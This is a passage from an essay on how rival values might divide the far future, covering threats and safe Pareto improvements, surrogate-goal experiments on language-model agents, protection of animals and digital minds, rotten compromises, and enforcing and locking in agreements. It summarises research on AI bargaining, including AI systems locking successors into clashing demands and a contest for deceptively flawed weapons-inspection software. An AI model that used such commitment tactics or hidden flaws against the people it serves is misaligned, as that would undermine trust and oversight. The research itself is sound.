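| Linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views can share the same resources | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

So preventing threats helps the bounded views most, since supporters of different linear views would still have few good trades to make with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, and should give a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

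The last column is probably too optimistic about separate aggregation, because on that view even a little suffering from neglect or cruelty could still cancel much of a civilisation's value. No one has a good estimate of how many threats people would carry out. Forethought has not studied the question in depth and says little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

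### Laws and refusals

The obvious remedy is to ban threats. Most legal systems already prohibit extortion and blackmail, and many let people escape contracts they signed under duress. But Forethought notes that these laws do not cover every threat that would destroy value, which suggests that the line is hard to draw objectively. If the law lets Alice treat her animals as she likes, it may also let her announce that she will treat them badly. Outlawing the harm itself would be simpler, since nobody could then lawfully threaten it. But the parties would have to agree on what counts as a harm, and those who expect to profit from threats have a reason to refuse.

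Another remedy is to commit never to give in to threats. If Alice knows that Bob will refuse whatever happens, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. But the commitment has to be credible, and Alice has to learn of it before she makes her own. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, gives an example of how this can fail. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each finds out too late that the other has done the same. On a suffering-focused view, a failed refusal is especially bad because other beings suffer the consequences.

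### Making conflict less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however the original dispute would have turned out. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give it up. Both countries will raise an army either way, since a country without one risks invasion. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

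The two parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, so they may be unable to agree on a fair division. They can still agree to change the commissions' instructions. Each tells its commission to leave the army at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as war. The choice has the same structure as before, so the commissions should make the same decisions. Aliceland still gets the desert if it would have won it before, but any war that would have happened is replaced by a harmless quarrel. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the matching one, because otherwise one side could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

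The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions very mild. The second seems less likely to hold for human negotiators, who may be unable to fear a quarrel as much as a war.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids this difficulty by letting the parties keep their own goals. In its example, two countries that dispute a seaway first promise to let a public lottery turn each pair of written answers into real actions. Each country then writes down whether it would send the navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If both write "navy", the lottery sometimes gives them joint control instead of a war. The country that would have lost the dispute gets 2 points instead of 0, and the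 winner still gets 5. Outsiders can check that both countries have kept their promise, so courts or reputation could enforce it.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often such improvements exist in random two-player games, generating 50,000 games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common than earlier methods did. The paper also describes a scheme that works in almost any game where the players' interests are not exactly opposed. The players promise that if they would have ended in a damaging clash, they will instead choose a peaceful outcome and pay an outsider whatever they gain by avoiding the clash. They sell the right to this payment in advance and share the proceeds. They still lose as much as they would in a real clash,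 so they have the same reasons to avoid one, but the outsider receives what the clash would have destroyed.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine that Bob's AI agent cares as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping her from spending $100 on adverts that attack Bob's business. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Similarly, a suffering-focused negotiator could care as much about preventing some harmless use of resources as about preventing torture.

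Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Telling the model to adopt the goal worked much less well than further training or a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model checks for a threat to burn money, translates it into an ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original. The procedure also had the fewest side effects. The experiment shows that an agent can respond in roughly the right way, but Alice must also believe that it will. Since both threats work equally well, she might still choose the harmful one. The agent could discourage this by giving in to harmful threats slightly less often.

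None of these methods makes the terms fairer. If a threat has moved the bargain from 71 each to 87 and 50, a surrogate goal leaves those terms in place and prevents only the damage that would follow if the bargain failed. That may be why a threatener would accept one. A surrogate goal could still be very valuable to someone who fears agony more than the loss of galaxies.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects powerful AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but sees several ways this could fail. A party that knows conflict will be less harmful may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks. The other party might therefore agree to an improvement only if the first party's demands stay as they would have been without it. The parties may also prefer different improvements, so they again face the problem of choosing a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments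 make improvements more common but tend to make this choice harder.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest renegotiation. Each side lets a computer program make its decisions, and each program can respond to the other. If their demands clash, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both sides than the conflict. According to the Center, this can leave each party no worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded, but only under assumptions about what the parties believe and can verify. One version would replace a war with a simulated war whose result both sides honour. The simulated soldiers would have to be unable to suffer, since otherwise the war would harm them instead.

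### Bargaining early or late

The date of a bargain can change who gains from it. Most people today have urgent personal needs and only a weak interest in distant galaxies. Forethought points out that if Nash bargaining took place now, such people might get most of what they want from ordinary goods. A total utilitarian could offer them a comfortable life in return for their claims on a million galaxies. Once they are rich, they have no use for more comfort and may value further resources in proportion to the amount, so the same galaxies would be much harder to buy.

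A small movement that expects to grow has the opposite incentive. Tomasik thinks that concern for wild animals could become much more common, so he would not settle early for too little. On his curve, welfarists with a 20% chance of winning get about 34 points. If they waited, they would get about 61 points if their chance rose to 50%, but only about 22 if it fell to 10%. If those were the only two outcomes, waiting would give them a higher expected score as long as the chance of growth was more than about 30%. Tomasik compares this to Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

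Uncertainty can also make an early agreement easier. People do not yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they may accept a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew it favoured someone else. Tomasik adds that it would be easiest to divide the universe before the first probes leave, when nobody has had a chance to take more than their share. But an early bargain reflects the balance of power when people make it, and animals and future digital minds have no power at that point.

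Protection against threats may be the most urgent part of the bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk suspects that surrogate goals work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the other side would have good reason to distrust the party's demands, because someone who no longer has anything to fear from a threat might have set them. The parties could agree now on how to keep a failed negotiation from creating victims, and decide later how to divide distant galaxies.

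## Protecting beings who have no part in the bargain

A deal can please everyone who signs it and still be terrible for others. Suppose two civilisations agree that each may do what it likes with the minds on its own computers. Both gain, so the deal is a Pareto improvement for them. But the minds on those computers had no vote and nothing to offer in exchange. They are excluded beings, meaning the agreement affects them but they have no part in making it.

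| Excluded beings | Why they have no part in the bargain |
|---|---|
| Farmed and wild animals | They cannot understand or make agreements |
| Digital minds | Their owners control what they can do and say, and may have designed them to accept it |
| People not yet born | They do not exist, and the agreement may decide whether they ever will |
| Alien life | Nobody knows where it is, or whether there is any |
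| People who cannot leave their community | The community's leaders negotiate in their name |

Many past bargains have ignored people who had no part in them. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. This helped them avoid a war over territory that neither had mapped, but the people who lived there had no say. A treaty that divides unexplored galaxies could also leave any inhabitants without a say. Forethought notes that past wrongs such as slavery and the subjugation of women were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims.

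People can be excluded even if someone represents them. Kirshner (2018), in *Compromise and Representative Government*, points out that politicians make most political compromises and that voters can monitor them only imperfectly. For about ten years, US senators from both parties cooperated to protect the filibuster, which lets a minority block legislation and gives each senator more to bargain with. Because both parties took part, voters found it harder to know whom to blame when the government failed to act. Someone negotiating over galaxies for a whole religion or species would have similar opportunities to gain power for themselves and avoid blame.

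When power decides the terms of a deal, beings with no part in it get only what the parties want for them. Suppose two parties divide 100 units of resources equally and would get nothing without a deal. They could spend one unit on protecting a trillion digital minds from agony. If neither party cares about these minds, protecting them lowers the product of the parties' gains from 50 × 50 = 2,500 to 49.5 × 49.5 ≈ 2,450, so the Nash solution excludes the protection. If one party values the protection as much as 1.2 units of its own resources, the product rises to 50.7 × 49.5 ≈ 2,510, and the solution includes it. The number of victims and the intensity of their pain affect the outcome only if they change how much a party cares.

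Shulman and Bostrom object that weighting preferences by bargaining power gives no guidance to parties who want to help vulnerable beings regardless of how little power those beings have. But if every agent's preferences had equal weight, a digital thermostat might count as much as a person.

### Rotten compromises

The philosopher Avishai Margalit has tried to identify the deals that people should refuse whatever they stand to gain. His *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (2006) defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. Humiliation here means treating humans as if they were not human. He adds that the victims are usually not party to the agreement.

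At Munich in 1938, Britain and France gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, which was not a party to the deal. Margalit considers the pact rotten because of who signed it. The US Constitution of 1787 is a better test for a compromise utopia, because he admires its framers but objects to what they agreed to.

The Constitution avoided the word "slave", but several of its clauses protected slavery. Under one, three fifths of a state's slaves counted toward its seats in Congress. This was a victory for the slave states, since slaves could not vote and opponents of slavery would have preferred not to count them at all. Another clause prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and a third protected that clause from amendment until then. A fourth required states to return people who had escaped from slavery in other states.

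Margalit judges a society by the options that were live at the time. He thinks it would be ridiculous to blame King Hammurabi for accepting slavery 4,000 years ago, but abolition was a live option for Americans in 1787. The Heritage Foundation (2021) notes that no state outlawed slavery at the time of the Declaration of Independence in 1776. By 1787, courts in Massachusetts had ruled against it and Pennsylvania had begun to phase it out.

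In *Compromise and Constitutionalism*, Levinson (2011) acknowledges that anti-slavery founders would have said they had to protect slavery to create a country and probably to avoid future wars. He still classes this protection as a rotten compromise, unlike the agreement to give states equal representation in the Senate. The blog post *Sanford Levinson on the Three Fifths Compromise* (2013) adds that there may have been options other than accepting the three-fifths clause or having no constitution. The North also conceded the electoral college and the return of fugitive slaves, and nobody knows whether the South would have settled for less.

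Margalit's verdict became firmer over time. In his original lectures, he thought that the union had probably undermined slavery more than it helped maintain it, but that the verdict should depend on what the founders could reasonably have expected. Even if they sincerely believed that a union would end slavery sooner, he argued, the end had to be in sight within a generation, because it is wrong to sacrifice one generation for the next. James Madison defended the 1808 clause by pointing out that the old arrangement allowed slave imports for ever. In a later talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), Margalit called the acceptance of slavery a cockroach in the soup rather than a fly in the ointment. Starr's *Cockroaches and Compromise* explains that a single cockroach spoils the whole soup, while a fly can be picked out.

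The number of slaves in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to about four million in 1860, and slavery ended only after a civil war. We can't know what would have happened without a union, but this history gives us reason to doubt that an agreement that protects a wrong will gradually end it.

Margalit allows a rotten compromise only when it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. This exception seems right, but it is easy to abuse, since almost any negotiator can claim that the alternative would have been worse.

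His definition also fits human victims best. He singles out cruelty and humiliation because they attack the idea of shared humanity, on which he thinks morality rests. To cover pigs and digital minds, the definition would have to include severe, systematic suffering in any being that can feel. The time limit would also need to change, because a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain would live through twenty years in about a week.

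With those changes, the test can distinguish between futures that contain equal amounts of suffering. In the sixty-billion-year future described at the start, some owners abuse the digital minds they run. The settlers' agreement is rotten if it gives owners the right to do this, but not if it forbids abuse and a few owners evade the inspectors, even if the number of victims is the same. Someone with a lexical view may see little difference between the two futures, but in the second, anyone who finds a victim can do something about the abuse.

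### Factory farming

Factory farming works much like a rotten compromise between producers, shoppers and governments, although they never signed a treaty to create it. About 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, which hold roughly 23 billion of them at any time. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) takes these estimates from the Sentience Institute, a research group, and puts the share at 94% when farmed fish are included. The Sentience Institute warns that the figures are very uncertain. The number of fish on farms at any time could be from 39 to 216 billion, and official statistics record them only by weight.

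Most people say they disapprove of how farms treat these animals. Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 British adults in which 96% rejected keeping pigs for several weeks in cages where they can't turn around. No more than 13% approved of any practice in the survey. Yet about 60% of British sows spend weeks in such cages, and around 90% of British adults eat meat or fish. In a separate survey of about 2,000 people each in the UK and the US, 56% of UK respondents and 45% of US respondents supported a ban on factory farming.

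Global meat consumption is still rising, and the United States slaughters more animals than ever. In the UK, the number slaughtered has grown by about 20% in a decade because people have been switching from red meat to poultry, and it takes far more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. Ignorance partly explains these trends, since most American consumers believe the meat they buy comes from animals raised in good conditions. Shoppers also benefit from cheap meat every day, and the animals can't offer them anything in return for better treatment.

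Even a popular reform can move slowly. In the European Union, nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and in 2024 campaigners went to court, as Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) recounts. On 25 November 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty to publish a new timetable.

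The ruling does not require a ban. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains that the duty lasts only as long as the Commission intends to act. The Institute fears the ruling could discourage the Commission from making such promises in future.

In July 2026, the Commission announced that new welfare rules would come by the end of the year for hens and meat chickens, and by July 2027 for pigs. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports a leaked plan for a 12-year transition. Commercial laying hens usually live for less than two years, so the transition would last at least six generations. By Margalit's standard, this is acceptable only if a faster deal is impossible and the alternative is much worse. Few excluded beings are likely to have as much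 support as these hens, which had public opinion and more than 170 organisations on their side.

### Public concern for digital minds

Digital minds would probably start with less support. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 3,500 US adults in total, using nationally representative samples from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, about one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported a ban on creating it.

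*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers. In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for AI systems with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. The public's median estimates were a 30% chance that such systems would exist by 2034 and a 25% chance that they never would.

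Both surveys asked people how to treat AI systems that can feel, but owners may deny that their systems can. Opinions may have changed since, because AI has advanced quickly. But disapproval from 96% of the public has not freed British sows from their crates, so support from 38% for the rights of hypothetical beings is weak protection. The more popular policy, a ban on creating such minds, would protect them completely if people obeyed it, but it would also rule out the happy digital minds that a total utilitarian most wants to exist.

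### Servants who never complain

In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, a cow-like animal bred to want to be eaten comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body. One diner is horrified, but another replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends a milder version of this idea. He thinks people who build a robot that truly enjoys doing laundry do not necessarily wrong it, since they have not forced an existing being to change. Humans did not choose their basic desires either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree, and imagine a conscious space probe whose designers made it happy to die on a scientific mission to the Sun. They argue that any mind with human-like moral status should have enough self-respect to value its own life, and enough freedom to question the purpose its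 designers gave it.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take a position between these two. They tentatively suggest that giving an AI particular motivations is not generally wrong, but that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give that consent. They think consent is not enough, because designers can engineer it. If employers want obedient workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented. So Bostrom and Shulman add that a mind should be likely to approve of its own creation, and that people should avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve.

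Whether contented servitude is wrong depends on one's moral view. A hedonist has little reason to object if the contentment is real, but someone who values autonomy may find the arrangement worse because the servant can't see anything wrong with it. Both could still agree to check whether servants only seem content.

An auditor could not rely on what such a mind says, because its designers may have trained it to sound cheerful whatever it feels. Researchers who study animals have a similar problem and often look at behaviour instead, such as how hard a hen will push against a weighted door to reach a nest. An auditor could offer a digital servant a choice between its work and other activities while its owner was not watching. But this test could also mislead, because designers can shape a mind's choices as well as its words, and a mind may keep choosing something that makes it miserable,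 as people addicted to a drug may do.

The auditor would therefore also need to know how the designers made the mind. If earlier versions objected to the work and the designers changed the mind instead of the work, its present consent means very little. The auditor could compare what happens inside the mind while it works with what happens during experiences that are clearly pleasant or painful for it. This evidence would be harder to fake, but without an agreed theory of consciousness it could not settle whether the mind feels anything.

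Auditors would need access to private computers too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as an inspector, which could examine everything on a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its memories afterward. Anyone could check its source code beforehand. They also suggest an equivalent of child protection services, because owners could imprison, copy or torment minds without anyone noticing. Such protections might have to cover an AI's private thoughts, since a sufficiently capable AI could create other minds inside its own and abuse them there. Cryptography could make some of this abuse easier to hide.

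### Rights, guardians and impartial choice

The most direct safeguard is a minimum set of rights that applies in every territory, whoever owns it. It could ban the creation of minds in agony and guarantee inspections. This has a legal precedent, as Margalit notes that a treaty based on genocide, torture or slavery is void under international law. But a ban would have to be enforced. Slavery is illegal almost everywhere, yet the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021. That is about one person in 280, far more than the one terrible life in a billion in the sixty-billion-year future.

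Another safeguard is to appoint guardians for those who can't speak for themselves. Guardians for future people have a discouraging record so far, and they have depended on the institutions they were supposed to restrain. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 but later reduced the post to that of a deputy. Wales has a commissioner who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them.

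A guardian with a veto would have much more influence, because the parties would have to offer the excluded beings something better than no deal. This works for animals that already exist, but for minds that would exist only because of the deal, the guardian would have to ask whether they would be badly off. Somebody would also have to choose the guardian, and an owner should not represent the minds it owns.

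A third approach is to ask which rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles behind this "veil of ignorance". He argued that they would protect basic liberties first, and then allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that such a person would maximise average wellbeing.

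The two versions lead to very different choices about a vast future. Harsanyi's chooser would usually accept a one-in-a-billion risk of a terrible life, as someone with a linear view would. A chooser who followed Rawls and judged each future by its worst position would prefer a duller future with no terrible lives.

Either version protects only the beings the chooser might turn out to be. Rawls did not think his theory could naturally include animals. There are about 8 billion humans and 23 billion factory-farmed land animals, so someone who might be any of them would have about a one in four chance of being human. That person would hardly vote for today's farming, but someone who was certain to be human could do so without risking life as a farmed animal. Shulman and Bostrom point out a related gap in a theorem of Harsanyi's. The theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a society should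 maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, but it does not determine the weights.

The veil also works badly when the choice affects who will exist. A chooser who maximises average wellbeing would prefer a small, blissful population to a vast one that is slightly less happy, which a total utilitarian would reject. A chooser can't imagine being someone in an empty universe, so the veil doesn't help to decide whether a future is worse than nothing. It is more useful for drafting a minimum set of rights, once the negotiators have agreed whose lives the chooser might have to live.

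Bostrom and Shulman offer two principles that would help settle this. Both apply to beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. The principle of substrate non-discrimination holds that two such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination holds that they have the same status even if they came into existence in different ways.

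Equal status would not always mean equal treatment. For example, Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them. The essay *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* notes that many countries pay disability benefits without treating other citizens unfairly. Similarly, a government could pay humans a higher basic income than digital minds if humans needed more to survive.

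The same essay identifies a serious weakness in the substrate principle. Someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that any digital mind has interests. Applying the principles could also extend to digital minds whatever is wrong with how we treat biological beings. A digital mind exactly like a hen would have the moral status of a hen, and we keep many hens in cages. Bostrom and Shulman allow that some limited harms to animal-like computer characters might be justified if it were permissible to treat animals the same way. They add that there may be less excuse for harming digital characters, because designers may be able to achieve their goals without causing suffering.

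A floor of rights is the only one of these safeguards that would directly forbid the worst treatment. Guardians or inspectors would still have to enforce it. It would also have to cover beings that may be conscious, since waiting for proof that they are could leave digital minds unprotected indefinitely.

### Whether a right to leave is enough

A floor of rights would restrict how communities treat their own members. Nozick's framework of many utopias relies mainly on a right to leave, and Kukathas would let communities be as illiberal as they like as long as members can leave. Critics worry about internal minorities, vulnerable people within a group, such as women or dissenters in a small religious community.

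The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that a right to leave is often least helpful to those who need it most. In strongly patriarchal communities, girls tend to get less education than their brothers, marry young and learn early to accept a subordinate role. Many therefore lack education and a livelihood, and as Norton noted, a right to leave means little without them. To leave, they may also have to give up their family and religion, which they may value as much as those who stay do.

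The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar objects that a right to leave makes the victim solve the problem, while the community can carry on as before. She discusses the case of Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico. The tribe refused to admit Martinez's children because their father was an outsider, although it admitted the children of men who had married outsiders. A right to leave did not help Martinez, because she wanted her children to belong to the tribe. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that she could not challenge the tribe's membership rule in federal court.

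Shachar proposes dividing authority between the group and the state. For example, a religious community might decide who counts as married, while the state decides how a couple divides its property after a divorce. A woman whose community treated her unfairly could then turn to the state without giving up her religion.

Kukathas accepts that some communities will mistreat their members, but he distrusts giving a central authority the power to correct them, because such an authority can commit injustices of its own on a larger scale. His worry has some historical support. The Canadian and Australian governments took large numbers of indigenous children from their families, often in the name of the children's welfare. This risk is a good reason to keep the list of enforceable rights short and specific, but a weaker reason to have no list at all, particularly where people cannot realistically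 leave.

For a digital mind, leaving could be very easy or impossible. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind could survive a transfer from one computer to another, so it might emigrate as a signal travelling at the speed of light. But its owner would have to permit the transmission, and someone at the other end would have to run the mind. The owner could also keep a copy captive. A real right to leave would have to apply to every copy and guarantee a place to go.

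Even that would not help a mind whose designers had removed any wish to leave. Kukathas's Malaysian fisherman has never questioned his way of life, but nobody designed him to be unable to question it. An agreement could deal with this by giving communities different amounts of freedom. A community whose members could all understand the alternatives and move elsewhere might set almost any rules. One that kept animals, or ran minds that could not leave or could not want to, would have to meet stricter welfare standards and admit outside inspectors.

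## Making an agreement last while leaving room to correct it

Describing a good division of the universe is much easier than making sure nobody overturns it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this problem with their own proposal to leave humans a ten-thousandth of all resources. Both sides might welcome that deal when they make it, but once super-beneficiaries own almost everything and think thousands of times faster than humans, they could probably take the rest whenever they liked.

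Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, explains why this can prevent a deal. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they consider giving it 60% of the disputed resources instead of fighting. That would make the first country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more later. The second country can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Courts hold people and companies to their contracts, but sovereign states have no court above them, and rival galaxies wouldn't either.

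Assadi considers some substitutes. Each party could deposit something valuable and lose it if it cheated. The parties could also build robots together to enforce the treaty, but they would then have to trust the robots' design. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write harmless-looking software for inspecting nuclear weapons that two states had agreed to dismantle. The winning program could misidentify an object with a tiny amount of nuclear material as a real weapon, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

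### A majority that wants to keep the deal

Shulman and Bostrom suggest making sure that most of the powerful want the agreement to survive. People would create enough happy digital minds to form a large majority, and these minds would care about upholding the agreement and design their successors to care about it too. Other rules could stop a small group from outvoting this majority by copying itself. For example, anyone who made duplicates might have to share their vote with them.

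Small losses could still add up. Suppose that in each generation, one mind in a thousand fails to pass on its commitment to the agreement. After about 700 generations, fewer than half would still be committed. If people replaced digital minds with new versions every year, this would take only about 700 years.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a way to prevent such drift. People would train a very capable AI to enforce a constitution and store copies of the AI in many places. They could later reload the original to check whether its successors still followed the constitution. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it. Rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police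 AIs obeyed it. But Tomasik thinks it would be very difficult to preserve the goals of complex minds that keep learning for billions of years, and Assadi warns that future AI systems may understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains.

It may also be wrong to design minds to support an arrangement that favours someone else. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be loyal. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. Parents could leave their child's natural dispositions alone, whereas the designers of a digital mind have to give it some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with the loyalty, while designers could perhaps avoid such conflicts in a digital mind. These points are stronger if the minds live well and own most of the universe than if they are servants, because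 a servant's built-in consent is poor evidence of fair treatment.

### Checking on distant galaxies

Parties that want to keep an agreement still need to consult each other. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. The most distant galaxies would transmit digital copies of their representatives, which would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take another 55 million years to travel back. This would allow roughly 10,000 rounds of consultation in 10¹² years.

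As Tomasik notes, this ignores the expansion of space. Assadi cites Ord's finding that expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from each other within tens of billions of years, which leaves time for only hundreds of rounds. Each round would also take longer than the last as the galaxies moved apart. To a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain, the wait for the first reply would feel like 110 billion years.

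Negotiating within one galaxy would be far easier. Gravity will hold the Milky Way together while space expands around it, and a round of negotiation across the galaxy would take about 100,000 years. That is still about twenty times as long as recorded history, so most decisions would have to be local.

The parties could avoid much of this by reaching an agreement before the first probes leave. Under the two forms of agreement Tomasik describes, they could either give each party its own territory or send the same mixture of parties everywhere.

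| | Separate territories | Every party in every region |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before launch | Inspect each party's probes and their destinations | Inspect one shared design |
| Checks after arrival | Use telescopes or visiting inspectors | Neighbours watch each other |
| Main way to cheat | Settle someone else's galaxies, or abuse minds out of sight | Destroy the other parties in a region |
| If one party's values change | It controls its whole territory | The others can resist it in each region |

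If the parties held separate territories, they might see through telescopes, millions of years later, that settlers had dismantled a galaxy they had promised to leave alone. They would have no such way to check how an owner was treating the minds on a computer there. The parties could send inspectors, but Tomasik asks what would stop the hosts from destroying them. The hosts might have to prove at the next congress that they had not interfered, but he doubts that anyone could verify this.

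If the parties are mixed together, they can check each other locally. Deep ecologists and animal welfarists would live in every galaxy, each with enough power to restrain the other. Local checking can work well on a small scale, as an example from Assadi shows. In the 1970s, the licensed fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves, without outside authority.

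If the parties share every galaxy, one party might wipe out the others in some of them, and distant allies might learn of it too late to help. If this had an independent 1% chance of happening in each of 20 billion galaxies, about 200 million would each end up under a single party's control. If the galaxies were instead divided into four equal territories, one party whose values changed for the worse could ruin 5 billion at once. But the risks in a shared arrangement might not be independent, because a flaw in its design could cause the same failure in every galaxy.

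Mixing also gives up some of the benefits of division, because a preservationist wants whole galaxies without settlers. The parties could combine the two methods by dividing the territory and keeping permanent observers in each other's shares. The observers would need to be strong enough to defend themselves and to arrive with the first settlers, before there was anything to hide.

### Competition after the deal

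An agreement can also fail without anyone breaking it. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The rise of farming is a possible example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming could feed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over land. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer. In space, groups that used every star to build more ships could gradually displace groups that spent some of their resources on happiness, wilderness or art.

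Assadi argues that three things could prevent this: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If competition is sure to win without any of them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. If each has a 50% chance of being missing, given that the previous ones are missing too, that minimum is 12.5%. Getting it below 1% with equal chances would require at least 78% confidence in each safeguard. Assadi does not defend any particular figure.

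In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith separates arms races from competition with "locust-like" agents, two problems that people often confuse. An arms race leaves everyone worse off, so all the parties have a reason to agree to stop. He worries more about locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Someone who wants to create happy minds can compete with a paperclip maker by using the same strategy until the end, then making happy minds instead of paperclips. This doesn't work against a locust that burns most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, because whoever copies it has nothing left for happy minds. The locust also has no reason to agree to slow down, because it values consumption itself.

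If galaxies belonged to whoever arrived first, a slightly faster party could claim almost the whole frontier. If we ignore the expansion of space, a ship travelling at 80.8% of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 12 million years before one travelling at 80%.

One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, so locusts might destroy only about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about space warfare. The same reader pointed out that a race to launch probes would favour people who don't stop to think. Strong defences would make it more important to reach a galaxy first, because they would protect whoever had already settled it. So even if defence is easy, the parties would need to agree on who gets which galaxies before a race starts.

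A world of locusts might have some value. The locusts would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether such minds would also be conscious. He suggests that people might feel about this world roughly as they feel about nature today, though that will not reassure anyone who thinks wild animals mostly suffer.

Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, including limits on creating agents with locust-like values. This frightens him, because the same control could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Assadi has a similar concern about world government and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could be especially stable because its rulers would have no outside world where they could see a better way of life.

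### Protecting the weak without preserving mistakes

If people or machines enforce a compromise forever, they will also enforce any mistakes in it. Forethought quotes a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which says roughly that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was uncertain before and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. Lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. For example, if star systems are easy to defend, the first owners or their heirs could keep them indefinitely.

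In the past, death, invasion and new inventions have eventually disrupted most regimes. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove all three threats. Rulers might live forever or copy themselves, and they could design subjects who sincerely agreed with them. Even without this technology at the start, a government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

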